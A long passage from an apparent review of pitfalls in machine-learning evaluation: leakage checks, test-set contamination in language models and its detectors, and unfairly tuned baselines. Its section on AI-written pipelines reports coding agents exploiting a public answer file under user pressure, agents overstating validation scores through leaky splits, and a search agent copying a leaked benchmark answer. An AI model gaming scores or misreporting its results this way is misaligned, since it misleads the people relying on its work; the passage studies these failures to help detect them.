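The evidence on time order is thin too. Of 129 tables with a time-related column, only 14 outside currency trading had genuine timestamps. The 0.023 is the average effect across those 14 tables, and the effect was positive in eight of them. Credit card fraud contributed most to the average. Roth measured an effect of 0.12 there on a sample of 20,000 rows, but only 0.013 on the full 284,000. If the average includes the larger figure, using the smaller one instead would lower the average to about 0.015. On 92 tables of currency prices, where past prices should be little help in predicting future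 ones, ignoring time order made almost no difference.

Both studies used only tables with a yes-or-no outcome and planted leaks. Their figures may not apply to images, text or neural networks. Leaks that arise naturally can also be much larger than planted ones, as the civil-war papers show. The rankings can still help decide what to check first in an ordinary table: how the team chose the final model, whether any step used the test labels, and whether test rows have copies in the training data.

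### Searching the data

Searching for duplicates is the easiest check to automate. A program removes the identifiers, hashes each row, and looks for hashes that occur in both the training and test sets. This takes seconds but finds only exact copies. To find near-copies, the program measures the distance from each test row to the closest training row and compares it with the usual distance between neighbours within the training set. Someone then inspects the unusually close pairs, removes the test rows that have a copy or near-copy in the training set, and scores A and B again. If the gain shrinks by much more than chance would explain, the duplicates probably produced part of it.

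In a small table with columns such as sex and age group, unrelated people will often have identical rows, so a match isn't proof of a copy. A search for duplicates also misses rows that are related but not similar, such as front and side X-rays of the same patient.

Some near-copies come from the analysis itself. When few patients have a disease, analysts often use SMOTE, which creates extra cases by blending pairs of similar real ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites work by Vandewiele and colleagues on birth data, showing that running SMOTE before the split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Roth found that blending cases and simply copying them inflate results by almost the same amount. A search of the final files will find these pairs only if the team saved the files as they were after SMOTE.

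The second check looks for a single column that predicts the outcome too well, without training a model. A program treats each column's values as if they were a model's scores and calculates their AUC. An AUC near 0 is as suspicious as one near 1, because a model can reverse the order. Repeating the calculation with each value replaced by "filled in" or "blank" is worthwhile because it would expose the smoking field described above.

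In the civil-war data, columns that recorded wars according to other datasets should have come near the top of this list. A high AUC is only a reason to check where a column came from, because legitimate columns can score high too. The previous year's outcome, for example, predicts war very well and is known in advance. The check misses leaked information that is spread over many columns, as it was in Muchlinski's imputed data.

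The same idea works for text if the columns are simple properties such as length. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tests whether six surface features can separate true from false answers in 15 datasets. On HaluEval QA, a set of correct and invented answers, the features reached an AUC of 0.973, largely because the invented answers were much longer. A program could score well on this dataset without knowing any of the facts. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA. On BoolQ and PIQA, the six features barely beat guessing, with AUCs of 0.525 and 0.509.

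### Splitting by time and by group

A third check is to repeat the experiment with a stricter split. Baygin and colleagues recommend first deciding what will be new when people use the program, such as a recording, a patient or a hospital, and then keeping all the data from each such unit in either the training set or the test set. More elaborate cross-validation doesn't help if it splits the wrong unit. For instance, testing on one recording at a time leaves the same person's other recordings in the training set. Repeating that split many times gives a stable score, but the score doesn't measure how well the program works on new people.

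For data with dates, the program trains on earlier rows and predicts later ones. When each outcome covers a period, such as the next 20 days, the two sets also need a gap between them, or the last training outcomes will overlap with the first test outcomes.

A stricter split can lower a score even when there was no leak. In a test by time, the early models train on less data, which lowers the score. Roth controlled for this by running a second comparison with training sets of the same sizes but with the rows in random order. The difference between the two runs isolates the effect of time order. Some of that effect may come from real change in the world, which the score should reflect if the program will be used to predict the future.

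This check requires a date or patient column. It can't detect leakage through a column that stands in for the outcome, because that column predicts the outcome equally well on both sides of any split.

### Reading the code and refusing the call

*Data Leakage*, from the documentation of the data-checking tool DataEval, points out that several of the eight types are faults in the analysis, not in the data. A program can look for these faults in the code without running it, a technique called *static analysis*. The program follows each table from the line that loads it to the lines that split it, transform it, train on it and score it. If a step that learns from the data, such as choosing columns, receives the whole table before the split, the program warns the user.

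The standard early work is a 2022 tool by Yang and colleagues. Roth (2026) reports in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* that it detected three kinds of leak with 92.9% accuracy: overlap between training and test data, repeated use of the test set, and preprocessing before the split. In 2025, AlOmar and colleagues built the method into LeakageDetector, an add-on for a popular code editor. Truong and colleagues produced a second version that suggests corrections using a language model and also works on notebooks, which combine code and results and are where much data analysis is done. Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban used a more formal method that tracks which rows each variable could contain. About 93% of its warnings were correct, but that figure doesn't show how many leaks it missed.

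A warning about preprocessing can refer to harmless scaling or to an imputation that invalidates the result. The quickest way to tell them apart is to move the step after the split and see whether the gain changes.

Roth argues that detection comes too late and that software should block any step that leaks data. The proposed library has eight basic operations. The first splits the data and registers the fingerprints of the parts. The training operation accepts only registered training or validation data, and the operation for routine scoring rejects the test set. A separate operation gives the final test score only once, and the program stops with an error if an analyst tries to score a second model on the same test set. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, already offers part of this protection. Its pipelines relearn the scaling within each training portion, but it doesn't prevent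 an analyst from scoring 20 models on the test set and reporting the best.

Roth acknowledges that the library can't detect changes an analyst made to the table before the split, or a column that contains the outcome under another name, and that its record of used test sets lasts for only one session. The operation that makes predictions also seems to allow a workaround. It accepts any data any number of times, so an analyst could ask for predictions on the test rows and calculate the score in another program. The refusal therefore guards against accidental misuse more than deliberate misuse. Roth has not yet tested whether people make fewer mistakes with the library.

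Both approaches would have missed much of the leakage in the four civil-war papers. A code reader could in principle have flagged Muchlinski's joint imputation, and the refusing library would have prevented it if the team had used the library for that step. Neither would have helped with the two papers that loaded a file in which somebody else had already imputed the missing values, or with the columns that recorded the same wars the models were meant to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form, the *model info sheet*, on which researchers have to argue that each kind of leak is absent and justify the use of each column. They say it would have made the leakage detectable in all four papers. That is plausible, because researchers would have to state where the data came from, which code doesn't show. But the form's value depends on how accurate the answers are, and checking them requires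 the code and data.

None of these methods can detect test questions that were already in a language model's training data.

### Pipelines written by AI agents

AI agents now write many such analyses, and they can repeat old mistakes. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that two systems, AIDE and CatDB, tend to reproduce leaks found in public Kaggle code. Its three examples from each system show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Learning more from published results is hard because most benchmarks for such agents don't release the final code.

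An agent that tries to raise a score can also introduce new leaks, because if it tests many columns and keeps those that help, it will tend to keep the ones that give away the outcome. *LeakBench* (2026) studies this in models that predict medical risk, using artificial data and real hospital records, including about 430,000 admissions in the public database MIMIC-IV. It found that automated search tools and language-model agents pursuing a higher score repeatedly moved towards inputs that would not be available at the time of prediction. The paper's audit traces the origin of every input and fails a model if any origin is unrecorded. This is stricter than searching for suspicious columns, and it suits hospital data, where a field with no recorded time could have been filled in after the diagnosis.

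Pressure from users has a similar effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study of 13 coding agents on 34 machine-learning tasks. The simulated user saw only the score on a public file that included the answers, and kept asking the agent to raise that score. In 403 of the 1,326 runs, the agent exploited the file instead of building a better model. Stronger models did so more often, and greater pressure made agents do it earlier. A better score from a more capable agent therefore doesn't by itself show that it built a better model if it could read the answers.

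Agents can also mislead themselves without any such shortcut. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave four Claude models a table of daily financial data and asked them to predict how well each investment would do over about the next 20 trading days. They hid the dates and names so that the models couldn't rely on remembered market history. Each agent chose how to split the labelled data, built a model and usually reported how well it expected to do. The researchers then scored the predictions on later data using rank correlation, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Typical scores were between 0.10 and 0.13.

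In 26 of the 28 runs where the agent held out random days for validation, it claimed a score more than 0.2 above the real one. The outcome for one day covers nearly the same 20 days as the outcome for the next, so a random split puts near-copies of most validation days in the training set. In the 115 runs where the agent split the days in time order, the typical claimed score was 0.009 below the real one. The real scores came from data that no agent had labels for, so the leak inflated only the claimed scores, which are all that readers of an ordinary paper or report would have seen.

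How often this happened depended on the model. On seven of the ten prompts, Sonnet 5.5 held out random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in five and Fable 5.1 in none. Some Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap and chose another split. Instructions also mattered. When one prompt told the agents to keep groups of days together and leave a gap between training and validation, no claim exceeded the real score by more than 0.049. In the study of user pressure, an explicit instruction not to use the public answers prevented most of the exploitation. Anyone who gives an agent an analysis can specify the split in the prompt and keep a final set of labels where the agent can't reach them.

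## Test questions in a language model's training data

*Contamination* is leakage in which test questions or answers were in a language model's training data. Code analysis can find leaks only in the code it is run on, and that code usually begins by downloading a finished model, which another company may already have trained on the test questions. A team can therefore write faultless code, split its own data correctly, and still test a model on questions from its training data. Those data are hard to check because they can run to trillions of tokens, up to 36 trillion for the Qwen models according to Wu and colleagues, and the developer often keeps them secret.

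### Copies, paraphrases and answers

The training data may contain a test question word for word or in a changed form, with or without its answer. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) calls a word-for-word copy exact contamination and a changed form, such as a paraphrase, syntactic contamination. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) looked for copies of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The share of questions with a copy varied widely. For example, it was 1.6% for CommonsenseQA and 12.4% for HellaSwag. Most of the copies included the answer.

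Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this effect with 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four possible answers, one of them correct. Nothing in a task indicates which, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess and scores about 25%. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, then compared the two copies on every task. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The effect was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and smaller when Singh changed their structure (2.8 to 5.6 points).

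Paraphrases can therefore do harm. The effect sizes are a poor guide to commercial models, however, because each copy was trained on every answer 64 times and Singh applied the extra training at less than half strength.

### Looking for the questions

If the training data are open, a program can break each test question into short runs of words and search the data for them. This search misses paraphrases and translations. It can also raise false alarms, since a benchmark that quotes Wikipedia will overlap with any training data that include Wikipedia. When the data are closed, some researchers search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. It flagged the 13.8% whose search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. These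 matches show that the questions are on the web, but not that a given model trained on them.

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can use the partial-question test described earlier. Wu and colleagues ran it on six sets of problems. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word when given the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
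|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, and the models do not complete questions from them. The models also hardly reproduce Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so a test can be old without having been memorised.

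The test assumes that only a model that has seen a problem can finish it word for word. This assumption fails when the ending is easy to guess. Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of each, even though the problems didn't exist when Meta released the model. A tester therefore needs a set of problems newer than the model for comparison.

Missed contamination is a bigger problem. Although a completed question is strong evidence of contamination, a model can benefit from a question it can't recite, so failure to complete one is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tried a similar completion test on 11 open models whose training data are known. The test separated datasets the models had seen from ones they hadn't with an average AUC of 0.73, but it did little better than guessing for the two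 OLMo models (0.53 and 0.54).

### A p-value from the order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, look at the order of the questions instead. A benchmark's public file lists them in some order, which is usually arbitrary. A model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer that order, but one that trained on it may have learned which question follows which. The tester calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole file, then repeats this for m shuffled versions. If k of the shuffled versions are more probable than the original,

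p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. To get lower values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues divide the file into about 50 blocks. They compare the published order of each block with the average of its shuffles, then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

They checked the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets. The seven sets that appeared ten or more times all gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The three that appeared once gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the method did not detect them. In another experiment, the method became reliable when a test set appeared about four times.

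The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the published order of the questions is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files aren't in arbitrary order, because the test flagged them for models that couldn't have trained on MMLU. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, and it can't detect paraphrases or questions copied in a different order.

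### Old questions against new ones

A fourth approach compares scores on questions from before and after the model's training cut-off. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) does this with facts that changed at known dates. The comparison assumes the old and new questions are equally hard. If the new ones are harder, a clean model will look contaminated.

Writing a new set to match the old one makes that assumption safer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a new counterpart to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, nine models answered between 11% and 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions without web access, but under 2% of the new ones. With search tools, they scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new set than on the old, and the models' ranking changed. Not all of that drop is contamination, because a model can know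 an obscure fact from an ordinary web page without having seen the test question.

### How often the detectors are right

In the largest check of such detectors so far, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, 2026) applied three of them to 25 models whose training data were at least partly known. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

*LLM Dataset Inference* combines several measures of how well the model predicts each text, and compares the suspect texts with texts that were certainly not in the model's training data. *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* does the same with comparison texts written by another model. *CoDeC* puts another example from the same dataset in front of each text. This usually improves the model's predictions of unfamiliar text, but often worsens them if the model has memorised the dataset.

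The first experiment used four collections of text, each with a part that the models had trained on and a part that they had not. Testing both parts with four models gave 32 cases for each detector. LLM Dataset Inference classified 28 correctly and the post-hoc version 12. CoDeC labelled all 32 as contaminated, so it was right in half of them. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the two parts of each collection were alike. On real benchmarks, where the training and test questions can differ in style, it sometimes flagged that difference as contamination.

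Lau and colleagues, from the same Polish research institute, report much better figures, with an AUC of 0.96 for CoDeC and 0.95 for a related method of their own that needs only the model's text output. The two results are compatible, because Lau's group compared datasets the models had been trained on with different datasets from after the training cut-off. A detector can tell these apart by recognising a familiar kind of text. The group acknowledges this risk but argues that a change of topic alone would not explain why extra examples make predictions worse. Judging a claim about a test score requires answering a harder question, whether the model was trained on those test questions or only on similar ones.

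They also tried their method on five commercial models but got no clear result. Two Claude models mostly replied to the text instead of continuing it. On all five models, MMLU looked no more familiar than material from 2026. MMLU has been on the web for years, so this probably reflects an insensitive test more than clean training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* and found that reinforcement learning makes detection even harder.

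### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find test answers online even if its training data is clean. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined the logs of three search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with answers, from the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. In one case, the agent replaced its own calculated answer with the one it had found. When the researchers blocked the site and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, accuracy on the whole benchmark would fall by about half a point.

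Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on six medical benchmarks. That seems too high. The 4% matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on the questions for which its searches found no benchmark-related site (20.8%). These two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can have added at most two points, unless the detector missed some.

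Frequent exposure can also have little effect. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leak could hardly have raised its score. On a harder test, the same exposure could have determined the score.

Leaks are difficult to block. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, limited searches to pages from before a given date, but still got pages that revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Excluding a test by name can also fail. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, describe a mathematics contest on Kaggle whose second edition has a gold-medal solution that reuses code from the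 winner of the first. An agent tested on the first edition could find much of the solution under the second edition's name. Such concerns contributed to a pause in new submissions to the leaderboard of MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle contests.

A team can remove most of the problem by giving every agent the same fixed, offline collection of pages, provided someone has searched the collection for the test questions. If the task involves using the open web, the team can save the pages its agent visits, block any that contain answers, and rerun the affected questions for both A and B.

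### When both methods start from the same contaminated model

Suppose a team trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B further in two ways, A and B, and compares the resulting models on MATH500. Both models inherit the same memorised problems, but contamination can still affect the difference between their scores, depending on what the training changes.

Let m be the share of test questions that the starting model memorised, q the chance that the trained model recalls the answer to one of these, and r the chance that it can solve a question by reasoning. If the model reasons whenever recall fails, and the memorised questions are as hard as the rest, its score is

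r + mq(1 − r).

If A and B recall equally well, the measured gain is (r_A − r_B)(1 − mq). The better method still scores higher, but by less than its real advantage. With m = 0.5 and q = 0.8, a real improvement of ten points is measured as six.

If models A and B reason equally well but A recalls more answers, A's score is higher by m(1 − r)(q_A − q_B). Suppose a model memorised half the questions (m = 0.5) and can solve 40% by reasoning (r = 0.4). Training that raises its recall rate q from 0.3 to 0.8 then adds 15 points to its score, although the model reasons no better.

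An experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues gives some evidence of the first effect. They prepared two versions of a Qwen model, one trained on half the questions from six benchmarks, and gave both the same reinforcement learning on clean data. The clean version gained 2.1 points on average, while the contaminated one lost 1.7. With a Llama model, the clean version gained 2.1 points and the contaminated one gained 1.0. The formula predicts a smaller gain for the contaminated version, but not a loss. The contaminated Qwen model may have recalled less after the reinforcement learning, or the loss may be chance, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

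The most likely example of the second effect is the large gain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made on MATH500 when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues attribute this gain to memorised answers. They found that the model's MATH500 answers before and after such training overlapped by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for newly generated arithmetic problems. This is only modest support for their explanation, because the two kinds of problem call for different kinds of answer.

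The cause is still disputed, but possible contamination weakens many claims from 2025 that Qwen models learned to reason better from a few examples, from unlabelled problems or from their own confidence. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated several widely cited comparisons. Some gains shrank substantially or disappeared when the methods had equal computing budgets and the same prompts, and contaminated tests no longer counted as evidence of reasoning. Part of the correction was to baseline scores that had been too low. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards still works, but the 15-point gain on MATH500 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be partly recall.

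Contamination from A's own training data doesn't cancel at all, but the team chose those data and can search them for the test questions. For contamination inherited from the starting model, the most useful check is to measure the gain again on questions newer than that model. If A's lead holds there, memorised test questions can't explain it. If the lead shrinks, the cause may be memorisation of the older questions, harder new questions or chance. STILL-3's gain, for example, was much smaller on AIME'25 than on AIME'24, but with 30 problems in each test that difference could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues' generator produces 1,000 problems at each of 20 lengths, which avoids the shortage of new questions, but it tests only arithmetic.

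## Is the baseline set up fairly?

Even if A keeps its lead on new questions, it may be ahead only because B was set up poorly, which would violate the fourth assumption behind the X-ray claim. This can happen without anyone cheating because, as with bugs, a team has less reason to look for faults in the baseline than in its own method.

### Four kinds of fault

A team can choose a weak baseline, such as an old X-ray program when a much better one is freely available. It can tune a good baseline badly, perhaps by training it with settings that happen to suit the new method. It can also run a good baseline badly, which with language models usually means using the wrong prompt format, an unsuitable temperature, a token limit that cuts off long answers, or a faulty *parser* (the code that picks the final answer out of the text). Finally, it can give the baseline less compute, by training it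 for half as long or by allowing it only one attempt at each question when the new method gets eight.

Software can help with all four faults but can't fully settle any of them.

| Fault | What a program can look for | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | A trivial method, or a published one, that scores close to A | Which existing method is the proper rival |
| Bad tuning | Fewer trials for B, or a best setting at the edge of the range tried | Whether the range suited each method |
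| Bad running | A score below the published one, unreadable or cut-off answers, settings that differ between A and B | Which prompt is the fair one |
| Less compute | Attempts, tokens and training steps in the logs | Which kind of compute should be equal |

Mistakes in running the baseline are the easiest problem to detect, because they leave traces in the outputs. A program with access only to the experiment can't detect that the baseline was a weak choice, because nothing in the outputs shows that a better method exists.

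Weak or poorly tuned baselines have misled whole fields, and *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) recounts several cases. Lin and colleagues showed that linear support vector machines, a simple older method, are competitive with classifiers built on the language model BERT at sorting texts by category, and sometimes clearly beat them. Melis and colleagues re-examined two published improvements to the LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, and found that the gains came from more careful tuning. When all the models were tuned equally, the standard LSTM did best.

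### A twofold speedup from one setting

The best-documented recent case of bad tuning concerns pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from general text. Most developers have used the AdamW optimizer for this. Researchers have proposed replacements in many papers, typically claiming that they reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

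Several of the earlier papers trained their AdamW baseline with settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3, including a peak *learning rate* of 0.0006. The learning rate scales every adjustment to the parameters. Wen's group changed only this setting and trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that is no better than AdamW could therefore look twice as fast if its inventors tuned its learning rate but not AdamW's. In the group's search on a model of about that size, AdamW did best at 0.008, more than ten times the GPT-3 value.

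A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use identical settings, because the best settings can differ between methods. For example, *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for a similar optimizer called Lion.

So Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped. To measure speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss L as a function of the amount of training text D,

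L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

and solved it for the amount of text AdamW would need to match the rival's loss. The speedup is that amount divided by the amount the rival used.

No rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, multiply the gradients by matrices instead of scaling each one separately. Their advantage shrank as the models grew, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. These speedups measure the amount of training text needed, not the time. Each step of a matrix-based optimizer takes up to 10% longer in a good implementation, which could cancel nearly all of a 1.1-fold gain. On ten ordinary benchmarks, the 1.2-billion-parameter models with the most training averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon. Soap's inventors, who had tuned AdamW separately, had claimed a 1.4-fold speedup, among the claims closest to what the group measured.

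Comparing two optimizers halfway through training can also give the opposite ranking from comparing them at the end. Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss curves may cross during that phase, sometimes more than once. The group recommends comparing only finished runs.

The inventors of the optimizer Sophia did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW needed a much lower learning rate on that text than on well-shuffled text. With proper shuffling, Wen's group found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters. As with leakage, a flaw that both methods share can affect one more than the other.

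### Two careful studies that disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) made a similar comparison at about the same time in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models and also tuned every method, but ranked them differently. They found AdEMAMix and Mars ahead of Muon and Soap. Wen's group found Muon and Soap ahead of Mars and didn't test AdEMAMix.

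Wen's group attributes most of the disagreement to batch size. Its own runs used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other team's most thoroughly tuned runs used about 16,000 and 131,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so they should favour Mars and AdEMAMix, which are designed to reduce noise.

Batch size is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain the Mars results well. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with the smallest batches, improved as they grew, and was still near the top with batches of a million tokens. Wen's group offers a second explanation, that the learning rates differed, which seems at least as good. In one sweep by Semenov's team, the highest learning rate tried was 0.002, and Soap and a version of Muon did best at that value. Wen's group tried higher values on a model of 520 million parameters and generally found the best ones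 between 0.004 and 0.008. When the best setting is at the end of the range tried, a better one may lie beyond it, and a program can easily flag this.

A comparison can also be unfair to the new method. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived rules for how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, the advantage quickly vanished. This casts some doubt on the figure of 1.1, because Wen's group predicted its settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW.

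Speedups are also very sensitive to small changes in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss may fall only as the 0.05th power of compute, in which case a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. By the same formula, a speedup of 1.4 means a loss about 1.7% lower, and a speedup of 1.1 means one about 0.5% lower. A slightly wrong setting could cause differences that small. The claims of twofold speedups look wrong, since neither group found anything close to that against a well-tuned AdamW. It is still unclear whether the best replacements are 10% or 40% faster on models of a billion parameters.

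### How equal tuning removes a gain

Lee and colleagues studied LoRA and published enough numbers to show how a reported gain disappears. LoRA adapts a trained language model to a task using little compute. It keeps the original parameters fixed, trains two small matrices for each selected layer, and adds their product to that layer's parameters. A variant called PiSSA also trains two matrices per layer but starts them from the largest components of the original parameters. Its inventors reported an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

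The table shows a one-billion-parameter Gemma model's average accuracy on mathematics tests over three training runs, for some of the learning rates tried with a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | +4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | +3.14 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73% | 20.59% | +0.86 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |

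A team that trained both PiSSA and LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002 could report that PiSSA raises accuracy by half, while one that used 0.0011 would conclude that PiSSA lowers it. When each method gets its own best learning rate, PiSSA scores 20.68% and LoRA 20.46%, a gain of 0.22 points with a standard error of about 0.64. PiSSA was also slightly ahead at the two other batch sizes, by 0.61 and 0.33 points, so it may have a small real advantage in this set-up. With smaller LoRA matrices, it fell behind by up to 1.67 points.

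A method's design can limit which learning rates suit it. In theory, the best rate is inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the parameters move. PiSSA starts at a point where the curvature is roughly ten times higher than at LoRA's starting point, and in tests on a Qwen model it needed a learning rate about ten times lower. LoRA-GA chooses its starting matrices to imitate the first step of full training, but according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the imitation is accurate only if the learning rate is small enough.

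On the same Qwen model, LoRA and nine variants all peaked within 0.84 points of one another. Gaps were larger in some other tests, up to 1.81 points on a 13-billion-parameter model, and Lee's group notes that the inventors of another variant, LoRA-One, found a gain of about 2% even after a full search. The result therefore shows that a comparison at one learning rate is weak evidence, not that every variant is useless. Yet of 64 papers on LoRA variants that the group examined, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and matrix size together.

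A quick test is to run each method with the other's settings. In the table, PiSSA leads by 3.14 points at its best rate, but LoRA leads by 1.35 at LoRA's best rate. When the winner changes like this, the result depends on the settings. The test can still mislead if the search for settings was poor. Suppose a team had settled on a rate of 0.00002 for LoRA and 0.0002 for PiSSA. PiSSA would win at both rates, by 4.55 and 3.14 points, although its advantage after proper tuning is close to zero.

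### Starting scores that were too low

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the baseline is usually the same model before training. It needs no tuning, but researchers still have to run it properly. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in seven widely discussed papers with those from the Qwen developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who included Prabhu. The seven papers included the one on spurious rewards, one that trained on a single example, and three that rewarded a model for its own confidence.

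In most of the seven papers, the baseline scores were far too low. For example, the spurious-rewards paper reported 49.4% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert's group had measured 64.3%. In quite a few cases, the model's score after training was lower than its properly measured score before training.

Chandak and colleagues suspected the prompt format, the parser, the temperature, the token limit or a lack of worked examples in the prompt, but had to guess because the papers didn't always describe their settings. Any of these could create a false gain. If a model often solves a problem but writes the answer where the parser doesn't look, training will reward it for putting the answer in the right place, and the score will rise without any improvement in reasoning.

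Changing the prompt alone can move this model's score by about as much as training does. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025), the Spurious Rewards team found that a block of meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards had added. The team says its findings on training hold across several prompts.

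One reader raised the serious objection that Chandak's group had shown only that a better harness gives a higher score before training. The harness might add the same 15 points after training, in which case the gains would be real. The group agreed that the right test was to score each model before and after training in one reliable harness, but replied that, as far as it knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

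To see what is at stake, let d₀ be the number of points that the better harness adds before training and d₁ the number it adds afterwards. Then

corrected gain = reported gain + d₁ − d₀.

For the spurious-rewards paper, d₀ is about 15. If d₁ is also 15, the gains stay the same. If d₁ is zero, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to about 14, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to about 6.5.

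Other measurements suggest that d₁ is well below 15 for this model. Adding 15 points to the score after training with correct rewards would give about 93%, but the official Instruct version of the same model, which had far more additional training, scores 83.2% in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Hochlehnert's group found that reinforcement learning improved the model by at most about 15 points, which is close to what the formula gives when d₁ is zero. This comparison is indirect because the trained models differ.

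The critique therefore supports the conclusion that the seven papers did not provide good evidence of how much their methods improved reasoning, and that part of the reported gains probably came from fixing problems with format. It does not show that the methods fail. The reader who made the objection largely agreed. Chandak and colleagues also argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. That is fair when the claim is about reasoning, though a model that reliably follows a format is useful too.

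### Equal numbers of attempts

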